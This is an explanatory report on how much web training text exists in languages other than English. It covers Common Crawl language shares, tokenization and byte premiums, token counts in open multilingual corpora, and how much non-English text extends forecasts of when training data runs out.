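# How much training text exists in languages other than English

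## How is the text available in a language counted?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, and their developers need enormous amounts of it. Most of it comes from the public web, where English is by far the most common language. The amount of text in other languages, such as Hindi or Swahili, limits how well a model can learn them and adds to the total supply developers can use. Published counts disagree, partly because researchers use different units and count at different stages between the raw web page and the finished training set.

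The usual unit is the token. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of possible tokens. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) compared seven tokenizers whose vocabularies range from about 50,000 tokens (OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019) to about 262,000 (Google's Gemma 3, from 2025). Developers build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often occur together in a sample of text. As a result, text in a language that is common in the sample is cut into long tokens, often whole words, while text in a scarce language is cut into short fragments.

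Developers count text in tokens because a token count measures the size of a dataset and helps estimate how much computation training takes, which depends on the number of tokens the model processes. The main alternative is bytes, the unit of computer storage.

Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that copies a sample of the web roughly once a month and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 TiB uncompressed (a TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes). That is roughly 189,000 bytes a page, nearly all of it code, markup and other material that readers don't see.

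### From web page to corpus

Turning a crawl into a training corpus takes four main steps, though teams order and combine them differently. Extraction and language identification can raise or lower a language's count, while deduplication and quality filtering can only lower it.

**Text extraction** removes the code from web pages. Common Crawl publishes a plain-text version of each crawl, and its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 84.78 TiB of raw pages and 5.84 TiB of text, both compressed. A loose extractor keeps menus, cookie notices and login prompts, which inflates the count. A strict one removes them but also loses real text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. This is a sensible way to drop navigation pages, but it doesn't treat languages equally, because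 Chinese needs fewer characters than English to express the same thing. A short Chinese article can fail a test that its English translation would pass. Very long documents lose text before extraction, because Common Crawl cuts off each file at a size limit, which has been 5 MiB since March 2025 and was 1 MiB before (Common Crawl, 2024).

**Language identification** programs label each page, or sometimes each line, with a language. Two programs rarely agree completely. In *Infini-News* (2026), an archive of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, one program identifies 506.8 million articles as English and another identifies 521.3 million. The difference is under 3% of the English total, but if even a small part of those 14 million articles were assigned to a language with little text, they could outnumber the genuine articles in that language.

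Page-level labels also miscount text because pages mix languages. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked speakers of 109 languages and varieties to mark up web text. They found many English lines, including stock phrases such as "Post a Comment", among those labelled as other languages. A corpus that labels whole pages counts these English lines as Vietnamese or Swahili, and misses any Swahili paragraph on a page that is mostly English.

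**Deduplication** removes identical or nearly identical documents, such as syndicated news, mirrored sites, and the same product page at several addresses. How much text it removes depends heavily on its scope. A team that removes duplicates only within each crawl will report a larger total from the same raw text than one that removes them across all crawls (global deduplication), because it counts a page found in ten crawls ten times.

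**Quality filtering** removes pages that look like spam, lists or garbled text, usually with simple rules about length and noise. Rules that work for English can fail for other languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used an automatic filter to delete stray English lines from their data, but had to exempt Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Shona, Southern Sotho and Nigerian Pidgin because it repeatedly misclassified them as English. A team that didn't check for this error would have undercounted all five languages.

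### What Common Crawl's language shares measure

The figures that people quote most often are calculated before any deduplication or filtering. Common Crawl's *August Crawl Archive Introduces Language Annotations* (2018) describes the method. Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2), a program that can recognise 160 languages, reads each HTML page and returns up to three of them. The published table uses only the first, so the share for Polish is the percentage of HTML pages that CLD2 identifies as mainly Polish.

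This counts pages, so a two-line page counts as much as a book chapter, and a language's share of pages can differ a lot from its share of bytes or tokens. Latin is an extreme example. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, it is the largest predicted language by tokens after German and English, mostly because of a small number of very long documents that would add very little to a page count. The table also leaves out PDFs and other formats. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, found that about 90% of the April 2026 crawl was HTML. A language that CLD2 doesn't recognise has no share in the table, however much text it has.

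The newest available language shares are for the July 2026 crawl, CC-MAIN-2026-30. English had 40.58% of pages, Turkish 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists shares of the March crawl, CC-MAIN-2026-12, for the 30 languages in its test of grammar and translation. The table gives a selection, with the paper's estimates of speaker numbers.

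| Language | Share of HTML pages, CC-MAIN-2026-12 (%) | Speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 1,500+ |
| German | 5.98 | 135 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 125 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99 | 1,100 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 560 |
| French | 4.61 | 310 |
| Portuguese | 2.53 | 215 |
| Polish | 2.04 | 40 |
| Czech | 1.15 | 10 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | 200 |
| Korean | 0.84 | 80 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 |
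| Tamil | 0.049 | 85 |
| Icelandic | 0.038 | 0.37 |
| Khmer | 0.009 | 17 |
| Maltese | 0.003 | 0.52 |
| Fijian | 0.0001 | 0.35 |

Some large languages were not in the test. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts the largest of these, Russian, at 6.5% of pages, which would rank it second to English. Italian, Dutch and Vietnamese each have more than 1%, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), and Italian and Dutch probably complete the ten largest after English. Small differences in rank don't mean much. The figures that include Russian predate the March crawl and put Chinese at 5.6%, so a share can move by half a point or more between crawls.

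Speaker numbers predict these shares poorly. Tamil, with 85 million speakers, has only a slightly larger share than Icelandic, with 370,000. Part of the reason may be the detector, CLD2, which Burkert and colleagues think probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. The crawler is also part of the reason. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, and it has been asking speakers of other languages to suggest sites. The shares describe only one archive, and estimates of the English share of the whole web vary. Fijian, at the bottom of the table, has 0.0001% of a crawl of 1.97 billion pages, or about 2,000 pages.

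### From page share to tokens

A share can be turned into a rough token count with two assumptions. Take a language with 0.1% of the October 2026 crawl, which is 2.16 million pages. Suppose that each page holds 7,000 bytes of text and that a token covers 4 bytes, a common rule of thumb for English:

$$\frac{2{,}160{,}000 \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 3.8 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The 7,000 is a round number, but it can be checked against the August crawl. The crawl's extracted text averages about 3,000 compressed bytes a page. Compression typically shrinks plain text to between a third and a half of its size, so the true average is probably between 6,000 and 9,000 bytes, including menus and other boilerplate. The estimate is also slightly high because the share applies only to HTML pages, and correcting for that would lower it by roughly another tenth. All of these figures are before deduplication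 and filtering.

It is tempting to multiply by the number of crawls. Visokay and colleagues drew on 71 of them, from January 2019 to August 2026, and 71 times 3.8 billion is about 270 billion tokens. But successive crawls revisit many of the same pages. Of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl, only 0.7 billion had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. If a third of every later crawl were new in this sense, the 71 crawls would be worth about 24, or 90 billion tokens. (This is very rough: the proportion of new addresses varies, and a language's share varies too.)

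Common Crawl's monthly crawls can repeat a lot of text even though the measured overlap in their content is tiny, around the estimate's 1% error. Common Crawl measures this overlap by comparing digests, which are fingerprints of a page's exact content, so a new date or a different advertisement makes a page count as new even if the article is the same. New addresses can also carry old text. Finding out how much text a further crawl adds requires removing near-duplicates from the extracted text.

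### Why four bytes a token misleads outside English

Nearly all text on the web is in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one to four bytes per character. Unaccented Latin letters take one byte, Cyrillic and Arabic letters take two, and characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, take three, as do most Chinese characters. The number of bytes in a token therefore depends on the script as well as the tokenizer. In Gubler's samples of Hindi web text, Gemma 3's tokenizer averaged 9.3 bytes per token and GPT-2's averaged 1.7. The example above assumed about 15.1 billion bytes of text. If that text were Hindi, it would be 1.6 billion tokens with Gemma 3 and 8.9 billion with GPT-2. The 4-byte rule would overestimate the first count and underestimate the second.

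Hindi letters take three bytes each, so Gemma 3's 9.3 bytes per token is only three or four characters and doesn't mean that the model handles Hindi better than English. Gubler warns against comparing bytes per token across languages for this reason. A fairer comparison uses the same sentences in translation. On 1,012 such sentences, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o needs 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English and 1.82 times as many for Marathi, according to *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026).

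Token counts also depend on the tokenizer for languages written in the Latin alphabet. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that Yoruba takes 3.14 tokens per word with an older OpenAI tokenizer and 2.26 with GPT-4o's, while English takes about 1.2 with both. The same Yoruba corpus therefore has over a quarter fewer tokens with the newer tokenizer.

Counting in bytes avoids the tokenizer problem but keeps the encoding one. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, proposed a correction that they call the byte premium: the bytes a language needs for some content, divided by the bytes English needs for the same content. It can be split into two effects:

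$$\text{byte premium} = \frac{\text{bytes per character in the language}}{\text{bytes per character in English}} \times \frac{\text{characters needed in the language}}{\text{characters needed in English}}$$

Needing fewer characters can offset much of the effect of using more bytes per character. Japanese characters mostly take three bytes each, but Japanese needs so few of them that its premium is only 1.32. Georgian doesn't have this advantage, and its premium is 4.34.

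Arnett and colleagues calculated premiums for 1,155 languages from translated texts. For 188 of them, they used up to 100,000 matched segments per language pair and found the values that best fit all the pairs together. The results are fairly stable, since premiums calculated from a different set of translations, or from the Bible, correlate with these at above 0.9. The last column below uses the premiums to convert the earlier example's 15.1 billion bytes in each language into the amount of English text with the same content.

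| Language | Byte premium | English-equivalent tokens in 15.1 billion bytes (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 1.05 | 3.6 |
| Russian | 1.82 | 2.1 |
| Hindi | 2.37 | 1.6 |
| Georgian | 4.34 | 0.9 |
| Burmese | 5.10 | 0.7 |

A gigabyte of Burmese thus holds about a fifth of the content of a gigabyte of English. It is less certain that this adjusted size is a better guide to what a model learns. When Arnett and colleagues tested this on ten multilingual models, adjusted data shares predicted benchmark scores somewhat better than raw shares, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

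The correction also assumes a measured byte count, which the page-share conversion doesn't have. Its figure of 7,000 bytes per page is an average over a crawl in which English is the largest language. A Hindi page with as much content as a 7,000-byte English page would take up about 16,600 bytes. If Hindi pages are that long, the 2.16 million pages hold as much content as 3.8 billion tokens of English, and GPT-4o's tokenizer would split them into about 5.9 billion tokens. If they are 7,000 bytes long, they hold less than half as much content. Page shares don't measure page length, so they can't show which assumption is closer.

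## How many tokens do the open corpora hold in each language?

Teams that build training corpora can run a tokenizer over the finished text instead of guessing how long each page is. Several teams have released their token counts, which are the most direct measure of how much text there is in each language. Counts for the same language can still differ by a factor of two or more because the teams started from different crawls and discarded different text.

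### The early corpora

Researchers at Facebook released CC-100, with text in about 100 languages, in 2020. Researchers at Google released mC4, which covers 101, in 2021. Language identification programs attach a confidence score to each label. The Facebook team kept text that scored at least 50%, and the Google team kept text that scored at least 70%, whatever the language.

mC4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), but some very large languages had little text in either corpus. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, looked for 30 billion tokens of Hindi to train small test models, and neither CC-100 nor mC4 had enough without heavy repetition. The original token counts for both corpora come from other tokenizers, so they aren't comparable with the newer figures below.

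Google researchers released a third corpus, MADLAD-400, in 2023. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) recounted its tokens with Gemma 3's tokenizer and found 1.7 trillion in English and 2.7 trillion in all other languages combined.

### FineWeb-2

Hugging Face released FineWeb-2 on 8 December 2024, according to the data-labelling company Kili Technology, and the paper by Penedo and colleagues followed in June 2025. It is the non-English counterpart of FineWeb, Hugging Face's English corpus. The team took 96 Common Crawl crawls, from 2013 to April 2024, and started from the 60% or so of documents that FineWeb's English filter had rejected. The result is 20 terabytes of text: 5 billion documents in 1,868 language-script pairs. (A language-script pair is a language in one writing system, so Arabic in Latin letters counts separately from Arabic in Arabic script.)

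Instead of one confidence cut-off for all languages, FineWeb-2 has one for each. Penedo and colleagues trained models in nine languages on data cut at different levels. Arabic and Russian did best with cut-offs above 0.8. Swahili did best at around 0.3, and even that removes almost 65% of the documents labelled as Swahili. Testing every language this way was impractical, so the team derived a rule from the distribution of scores $X$ within each language:

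$$\text{cut-off} = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median}(X) - \sigma(X)\}\}$$

The cut-off is one standard deviation below the median score, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. The quality filters also vary by language. The limits on average word length, for example, come from text in that language, because Chinese words have far fewer characters than German ones.

FineWeb-2 also removes near-duplicates globally. The method, MinHash, reduces each document to 112 numbers computed from its five-word sequences, in 14 groups of eight. If two documents have a proportion $s$ of their combined sequences in common, any one of these numbers matches with probability $s$. The program treats them as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which has probability

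$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

The chance that two documents are matched as duplicates is 92% if they share 80% of their sequences and 5% if they share half. Deduplication will almost always remove a copy of an article with a new date, but it will usually keep a different report of the same event.

Together these steps remove most of the raw text. The March 2026 crawl alone has somewhat over 20 million Czech pages, yet FineWeb-2 has 66 million Czech documents, or 67 billion tokens, from all 96 crawls. The rough conversion from page shares would have given about a trillion tokens for Czech over 71 crawls.

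| Language | Documents in FineWeb-2 (millions) | Size (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 699 | 5,820 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 | 2,420 |
| German | 496 | 1,510 |
| Spanish | 441 | 1,320 |
| Japanese | 400 | 1,500 |
| French | 360 | 1,110 |
| Italian | 239 | 739 |
| Portuguese | 200 | 569 |
| Polish | 152 | 432 |
| Dutch | 147 | 398 |
| Indonesian | 100 | 349 |
| Turkish | 95 | 285 |
| Standard Arabic | 62 | 294 |
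| Slovak | 30 | 85 |
| Hindi | 22 | 121 |
| Bengali | 15 | 87 |
| Urdu | 5 | 20 |

The first ten languages have 75% of the documents. Adjusted for the byte premiums of Arnett and colleagues, Russian's 5.8 terabytes hold about as much content as 3.2 terabytes of English. This reduces Russian's lead over German from four times to a little over twice. Hindi has fewer documents than Slovak, which has five million speakers, and its 121 gigabytes are equivalent to about 51 gigabytes of English after the same adjustment.

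Further down the list, some counts are hard to believe. FineWeb-2 lists 506 million words of Middle High German, a form of German that died out around 1500, and only slightly more (570 million) of Swahili. Most of the text labeled Middle High German is probably something else.

### HPLT 3.0

The largest open collection comes from HPLT (High Performance Language Technologies), an academic project with EU funding. It draws on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that has run its own large crawls. Version 2.0 started from 4.5 petabytes (4,500 terabytes) of raw pages, according to *HPLT's Second Data Release*. Version 3.0, released in late 2025, started from 7.2 petabytes. About 3.3 petabytes came from Internet Archive crawls from 2012 to 2020, and the rest from 57 Common Crawl crawls from 2014 to 2025. Oepen and colleagues count 16 trillion tokens of English in version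 3.0 and 13 trillion in other languages. HPLT counts 198 language-script combinations, far fewer than FineWeb-2 has.

Totals for these corpora depend on the unit used. *HPLT's Second Data Release* gives the size of version 2.0 as 7.6 trillion tokens, but HPLT announced the same release as having 7.6 trillion words separated by spaces. The release has 11.1 trillion tokens when counted with the Gemma 3 tokenizer.

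No multilingual corpus of original text larger than HPLT 3.0 seems to have come out in 2026. In May, *Very Large-Scale Multilingual Resources for LLMs and MT* (Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) still described HPLT 3.0 as probably the largest generally available multilingual collection. *ÜberWeb* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token corpus, but less than 8% of it, or under 1.6 trillion tokens, is multilingual. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) has 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine translated from the same sample of 155 million English documents. HPLT is preparing a version 4.0, which will include the whole pool of documents before deduplication and filtering, about 500 terabytes compressed.

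### The same languages in four corpora

Oepen and colleagues ran Gemma 3's tokenizer over all four recent corpora, which removes the largest obstacle to comparing them.

| Billions of Gemma 3 tokens | MADLAD-400 | FineWeb-2 | HPLT 2.0 | HPLT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 254 | 329 | 471 | 658 |
| French | 269 | 292 | 379 | 584 |
| Czech | 50 | 67 | 95 | 126 |
| Ukrainian | 31 | 49 | 60 | 81 |
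| Finnish | 34 | 48 | 53 | 73 |
| Basque | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| All except English | 2,700 | 4,900 | 7,200 | 13,000 |
| English | 1,700 | 17,000 (FineWeb) | 3,900 | 16,000 |

The Finnish token count more than doubles from the first column to the last, though the number of people writing Finnish has hardly changed. The increase has several causes.

Some of the growth comes from more raw data. HPLT 3.0 started from 60% more raw pages than HPLT 2.0, including almost five times as much of Common Crawl, and has about 37% more Finnish text. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0 have similar totals, although their sources were mostly different.

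Text extraction changes the length of documents more than their number. FineWeb-2 has slightly more Finnish documents than HPLT 2.0 (37 million against 35 million) but fewer tokens, because its documents are shorter (an average of 1,324 tokens against 1,538). Both teams extracted text with Trafilatura, but differences in filtering could also explain the gap. For version 3.0, HPLT retuned Trafilatura to favour clean text over complete text, and the average fell to 1,491 tokens, which by itself would have lowered the total token count.

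Stricter deduplication also lowered the Finnish count in HPLT 3.0, so the increase from 53 to 73 billion tokens understates the growth in distinct text. HPLT 2.0 removed duplicates only within each collection of crawls, while HPLT 3.0 removes them across all crawls for Finnish. On average across languages, the share of paragraph-like segments that are unique rose from 52% to 73%. If Finnish matched those averages and the same shares applied to tokens, its unique text would have nearly doubled, from about 28 billion tokens to 53 billion.

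Filtering probably explains much of MADLAD-400's low figure. The corpus has 20 million Finnish documents, far fewer than the others, but they are the longest on average, at 1,673 tokens. Its developers did more manual checking of individual languages than the other teams, according to *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón and colleagues, 2025), a survey of corpora for the European OpenEuroLLM project.

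Norwegian does not follow the Finnish pattern. FineWeb-2 has 53 billion tokens of Norwegian and HPLT 3.0 has 52 billion, even though HPLT 3.0 drew on more raw data. For Greek, the OpenEuroLLM catalogue lists 32 billion tokens in MADLAD-400, 51 billion in FineWeb-2 and 116 billion in HPLT 2.0. Counts of the same corpus can also differ. The catalogue lists 279 billion tokens for the French part of FineWeb-2, against 292 billion in the table, because the catalogue's copy has about 17 million fewer documents.

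The corpora contain many of the same pages, so adding the columns together would count those pages more than once. The catalogue uses the largest single count for each language as a conservative estimate. On that basis, English was the only one of the project's 36 European languages with over a trillion tokens in mid-2025. German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Polish, Dutch and Greek had over 100 billion each, and Czech has since passed that mark in HPLT 3.0. Most of the rest had between 10 and 100 billion. Irish and Maltese had less than one billion.

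### Deduplication and the English share

English makes up 35% of the tokens in HPLT 2.0, 38% in MADLAD-400, 55% in HPLT 3.0 and 78% in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 combined. These corpora all sample roughly the same web, and much of the difference comes from removing duplicates less strictly in English than in other languages.

Hugging Face deduplicated FineWeb's English text only within each crawl, but deduplicated FineWeb-2 across all crawls. As a result, an English article that stayed online for years can appear many times in the combined corpus, while a Polish one can appear only once. This raises English's share of the documents. About 40% of documents initially passed the English filter, but FineWeb ended up with 24 billion documents and FineWeb-2 with 5 billion, making the combined corpus 83% English. If the other languages had kept documents at the English rate, FineWeb-2 would have around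 36 billion. Different filters and a few extra English crawls must account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

HPLT 3.0 has a milder version of the problem. It removes duplicates globally in every language except English, Russian and Chinese, which were too large to process that way with a reasonable amount of computing. The remaining duplicates inflate both the English count and the 13 trillion tokens for other languages, which include Russian and Chinese. They also skew comparisons between Russian and Spanish. HPLT 2.0 applied the same rule to every language, so its ratio of English to other text is fairer, even though its totals contain more repeats. Any estimate of how much other languages add to the total supply depends heavily on which of these ratios it uses.

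A second copy of a page doesn't add to the stock of text in a language, but there is a reasonable case for keeping some duplicates in training data. FineWeb's developers argued that global deduplication can make English models worse, because it cuts good pages down to one copy and keeps bad pages that appear only once. Penedo and colleagues found some support for this in other languages. Their quality filters removed an above-average share of documents that had appeared only once and of those with the most copies. Documents with a moderate number of copies tended to be better. FineWeb-2 therefore records how many copies each document had, and developers can repeat the better ones up to ten times.

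### What PDFs add

All the corpora above consist mainly of web pages. PDFs are only about 0.6% of Common Crawl, but they tend to be long reports, papers and manuals. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens made from these PDFs.

The PDFs were difficult to collect because Common Crawl cuts off large files. In one crawl from early 2023, about 26% of PDFs were truncated, compared with 2% of HTML pages. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million truncated files again and recovered 137 million usable PDFs. Many of the rest had disappeared from the web. The team then took the text directly from files that contained it and ran optical character recognition on scanned ones.

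According to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, the final corpus contains 475 million documents, including over 1.1 trillion tokens of English. That leaves up to about 1.9 trillion tokens for other languages, nearly 40% of the size of FineWeb-2. However, the two token counts may use different tokenizers, and some PDFs repeat text that is also on web pages. The average PDF has around 6,300 tokens, more than six times as many as the average FineWeb-2 document.

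FinePDFs is also a useful check on the English share, because Hugging Face deduplicated every language in it globally, including English. English makes up about 37% of it, close to the share in HPLT 2.0. PDFs aren't typical of the web, and the English files went through an extra spam filter, so the match may be partly luck.

### How much of the text is usable

Native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read random samples of HPLT 3.0, averaging 348 documents per language. They marked pornography, text in the wrong language, "artifacts" such as leftover menus and truncated text, and "unnatural" text such as keyword lists and obvious machine translation. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for some of the languages.

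| Language | Artifacts (% of documents) | Unnatural text (%) | Wrong language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 0–3 | 0–1 | 0–2 |
| German | 0–3 | 5–13 | 0–1 |
| Czech | 4–7 | 24–30 | 0–1 |
| Finnish | 15–20 | 7–11 | 0 |
| Hindi | 20–33 | 1–6 | 0–4 |
| English | 29–43 | 0–5 | 0–1 |
| Japanese | 47–61 | 13–23 | 0–1 |
| Serbian | 48–75 | 6–27 | 0–6 |
| Bosnian | 52–62 | 3–8 | 66–75 |

The share of unnatural documents is a better measure of waste than the first column, because a document with a stray menu in it is still mostly usable. If the unnatural Finnish documents are of average length, they account for 5 to 8 billion of the 73 billion tokens. But the intervals cover only sampling error, and the readers disagreed about what counts as unnatural. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%.

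Wrong-language text is rare in most of the samples, but most of the text labelled Bosnian is Serbian, a very similar language. The same problem may well affect the Bosnian counts in other corpora, which are 16 billion tokens in FineWeb-2, 15 billion in HPLT 2.0 and only 0.06 billion in MADLAD-400. None of these is a trustworthy estimate of how much Bosnian text exists.

Random samples also don't reveal where the bad text comes from. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave a language model tools to search 26.5 million documents of Slovak FineWeb-2 for systematic faults, and a native speaker checked samples of what it found. The largest fault was a machine-generated content farm spread over 2,851 sites on two free hosting domains. It accounts for 5.3% of the documents and, because its pages are long, 12.3% of the words. The farm is almost absent before 2022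 but makes up 38.7% of the Slovak documents from one crawl in 2023.

The usual filters were unlikely to catch the farm, because its pages are in fluent enough Slovak to get a mean language score of 0.98 and none has enough near-copies to look suspicious. Even much stricter settings would have kept 87% of it. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 pages sampled from the farm defective, compared with 2 of 25 drawn at random from the whole corpus. By the OpenEuroLLM catalogue's count, Slovak FineWeb-2 has 29 billion tokens, so the farm could account for about 3.6 billion, more than all the Basque text in HPLT 3.0.

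A larger corpus doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Oepen and colleagues trained a separate 2.15-billion-parameter model for each language and corpus, using 100 billion tokens each time, and compared the four corpora's average scores across seven languages. MADLAD-400, the smallest corpus, came first. HPLT 3.0 was second, and HPLT 2.0 and FineWeb-2 were about level behind it. The researchers don't have an explanation yet. MADLAD-400 came first even though more of its text was repeated in training. It has only 34 billion tokens of Finnish, for example, so the Finnish model saw them about three times.

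## How much does non-English text add to the total supply?

Text in other languages probably lets developers keep enlarging their training sets for about one year longer, perhaps two, than English text alone would. The estimate depends on how much of the web is in English and how fast training sets grow. It also assumes that a token in another language is as useful as a token in English, which is doubtful.

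### Epoch AI's estimate of the stock

The usual starting point is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It estimates how much public text people have written and when developers will have used all of it. The basic calculation converts pages to tokens as before, at 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token. Common Crawl had about 75 billion distinct addresses, which gives roughly 130 trillion tokens.

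The indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, is harder to count because Google doesn't publish the size of its index. Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words whose frequency they knew from RefinedWeb, a corpus of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word occurs on one page in 1,000 and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was about 250 billion pages, though the estimates from individual words varied widely. After simulating the uncertainty in every input, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

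Both totals are meant to cover all languages, so scaling them up to account for non-English text would count that text twice. A third total, 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, includes private messages and closed platforms, which developers mostly can't use.

Much of the indexed text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance, and that training on the same text repeatedly can be as useful as having up to five times as much of it. These adjustments reduce the 510 trillion tokens to an effective stock of about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

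The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Historically, they had grown about 2.4-fold a year (0.38 orders of magnitude). At that rate, they would grow 30-fold in just under four years, by 2028. The published forecast combines this trend with a projection based on computing power. Its median is also 2028, and its 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. Developers often train models on more text than is optimal for the computation they use, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. If they use five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the date moves to 2027.

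Epoch AI doesn't seem to have revised the estimate since. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University, still gives the range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

### How much of the web is in English?

Published figures for the English share of the web range from about 20% to about 50%. They count different things, and one is modelled rather than measured.

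| Source | What the percentage describes | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, March 2026 | HTML pages in one crawl, labelled by a program | 41.1 | 5.0 |
| W3Techs, June 2026 | Websites whose language is known | 49.7 | – |
| OBDILCI, April 2026 | Pages on the million most visited sites, labelled by a program | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| OBDILCI, April 2026 | Pages on the whole web, modelled | 20.1 | 19.0 |

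Villalobos and colleagues used 45% for the English share of Common Crawl, and the share has since fallen slightly. This is the most relevant figure for training data because it measures pages that developers can download, although the crawler and the labelling program probably both undercount some other languages.

W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by top level domains* (2026) counts websites, so a ten-page site has the same weight as one with ten million pages. Its percentages also leave out every site whose language W3Techs couldn't determine.

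The lowest estimates of English's share come from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet. Its researchers ran a new language detector on the million most visited sites, and OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026) reports the result as 22% English. The researchers argue that earlier methods favoured English by ignoring sites with versions in several languages. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 34% of the top million sites are multilingual, with seven languages each on average, so the million sites have about three million language versions.

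The OBDILCI and W3Techs figures may be more compatible than they look. If OBDILCI's percentage counts each language version of a site equally, 22% of three million versions is about 650,000 in English, enough for nearly two-thirds of the sites to have one. English could easily be the main language of half of all websites while accounting for only a fifth of the versions.

OBDILCI's figure for the whole web is weaker evidence because it comes from a model that relies heavily on how many speakers of each language are online. The model therefore gives widely spoken languages larger shares. It gives Hindi 3.8% of pages, compared with 0.75% on the most visited sites, and Polish 0.56%, compared with 2.6% on those sites. OBDILCI attributes the differences to the list of popular sites, whose ranking sources favour European languages. That objection to the list is reasonable, but it doesn't show that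 the model is right. Hindi speakers may write less on the open web, or write there in English.

Chinese is the clearest test of the model, which gives it almost as many pages as English. On the most visited sites and in Common Crawl, it has about an eighth as many. The two sources may agree partly by luck, since they differ by a factor of two on the ratio of German to English, and both probably cover China poorly. Even so, neither supports anything close to 19%. If the missing Chinese text exists, much of it is probably on platforms that outside crawlers can't reach, so it would be more useful to the companies that own those platforms than to developers elsewhere.

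Chinese alone doesn't explain the low English share. Cutting Chinese text in the whole-web model to an eighth of the amount of English text would raise the English share from 20% to only 24%.

### From shares to years

If English is a share $s$ of all text, the total is $1/s$ times the English text. With training sets growing by $g$ orders of magnitude a year, the extra text lasts for

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\log_{10}(1/s)}{g}$$

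years. At 45% English, the total is 2.2 times the English stock, and at Epoch AI's historical rate of 0.38 the delay is 0.9 years. At 20%, the total is five times the English stock and the delay is 1.8 years. These delays are relative to training on English alone. The 2028 date already includes other languages, so a developer who used only English would run out in about 2027 with a 45% share, or 2026 with a 20% share.

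The same calculation works for the open corpora, where the shares are of tokens instead of pages or sites.

| Basis | English share (%) | Total as a multiple of English | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb with FineWeb-2 | 78 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| HPLT 3.0 | 55 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Common Crawl pages (Epoch AI's figure) | 45 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| MADLAD-400 | 38 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| FinePDFs | 37 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
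| HPLT 2.0 | 35 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Whole web (OBDILCI's model) | 20 | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The two lowest multiples are misleadingly low, because Hugging Face and HPLT removed duplicates less strictly in English than in most other languages. Hugging Face also keeps adding English crawls to *FineWeb*, whose dataset card lists 18.5 trillion tokens, up from 15 trillion at first. Each addition lowers the multiple without removing any non-English text. The corpora that treat languages more evenly have multiples of 2.6 to 2.8. Together with Common Crawl's page share, they suggest that the multiple is between 2 and 3 for text that developers can collect, and that the delay is about a year.

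Faster growth would shorten the delay. In a separate Epoch AI trend, language datasets grow 3.7 times a year, which would reduce the delay to 0.6 years at 45% English and 1.2 years at 20%. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The optimal amount of data grows with the square root of compute, so it would grow more slowly, at about 2.2 times a year, and the delays would be 1.0 years at 45% English and 2.0 years at 20%.

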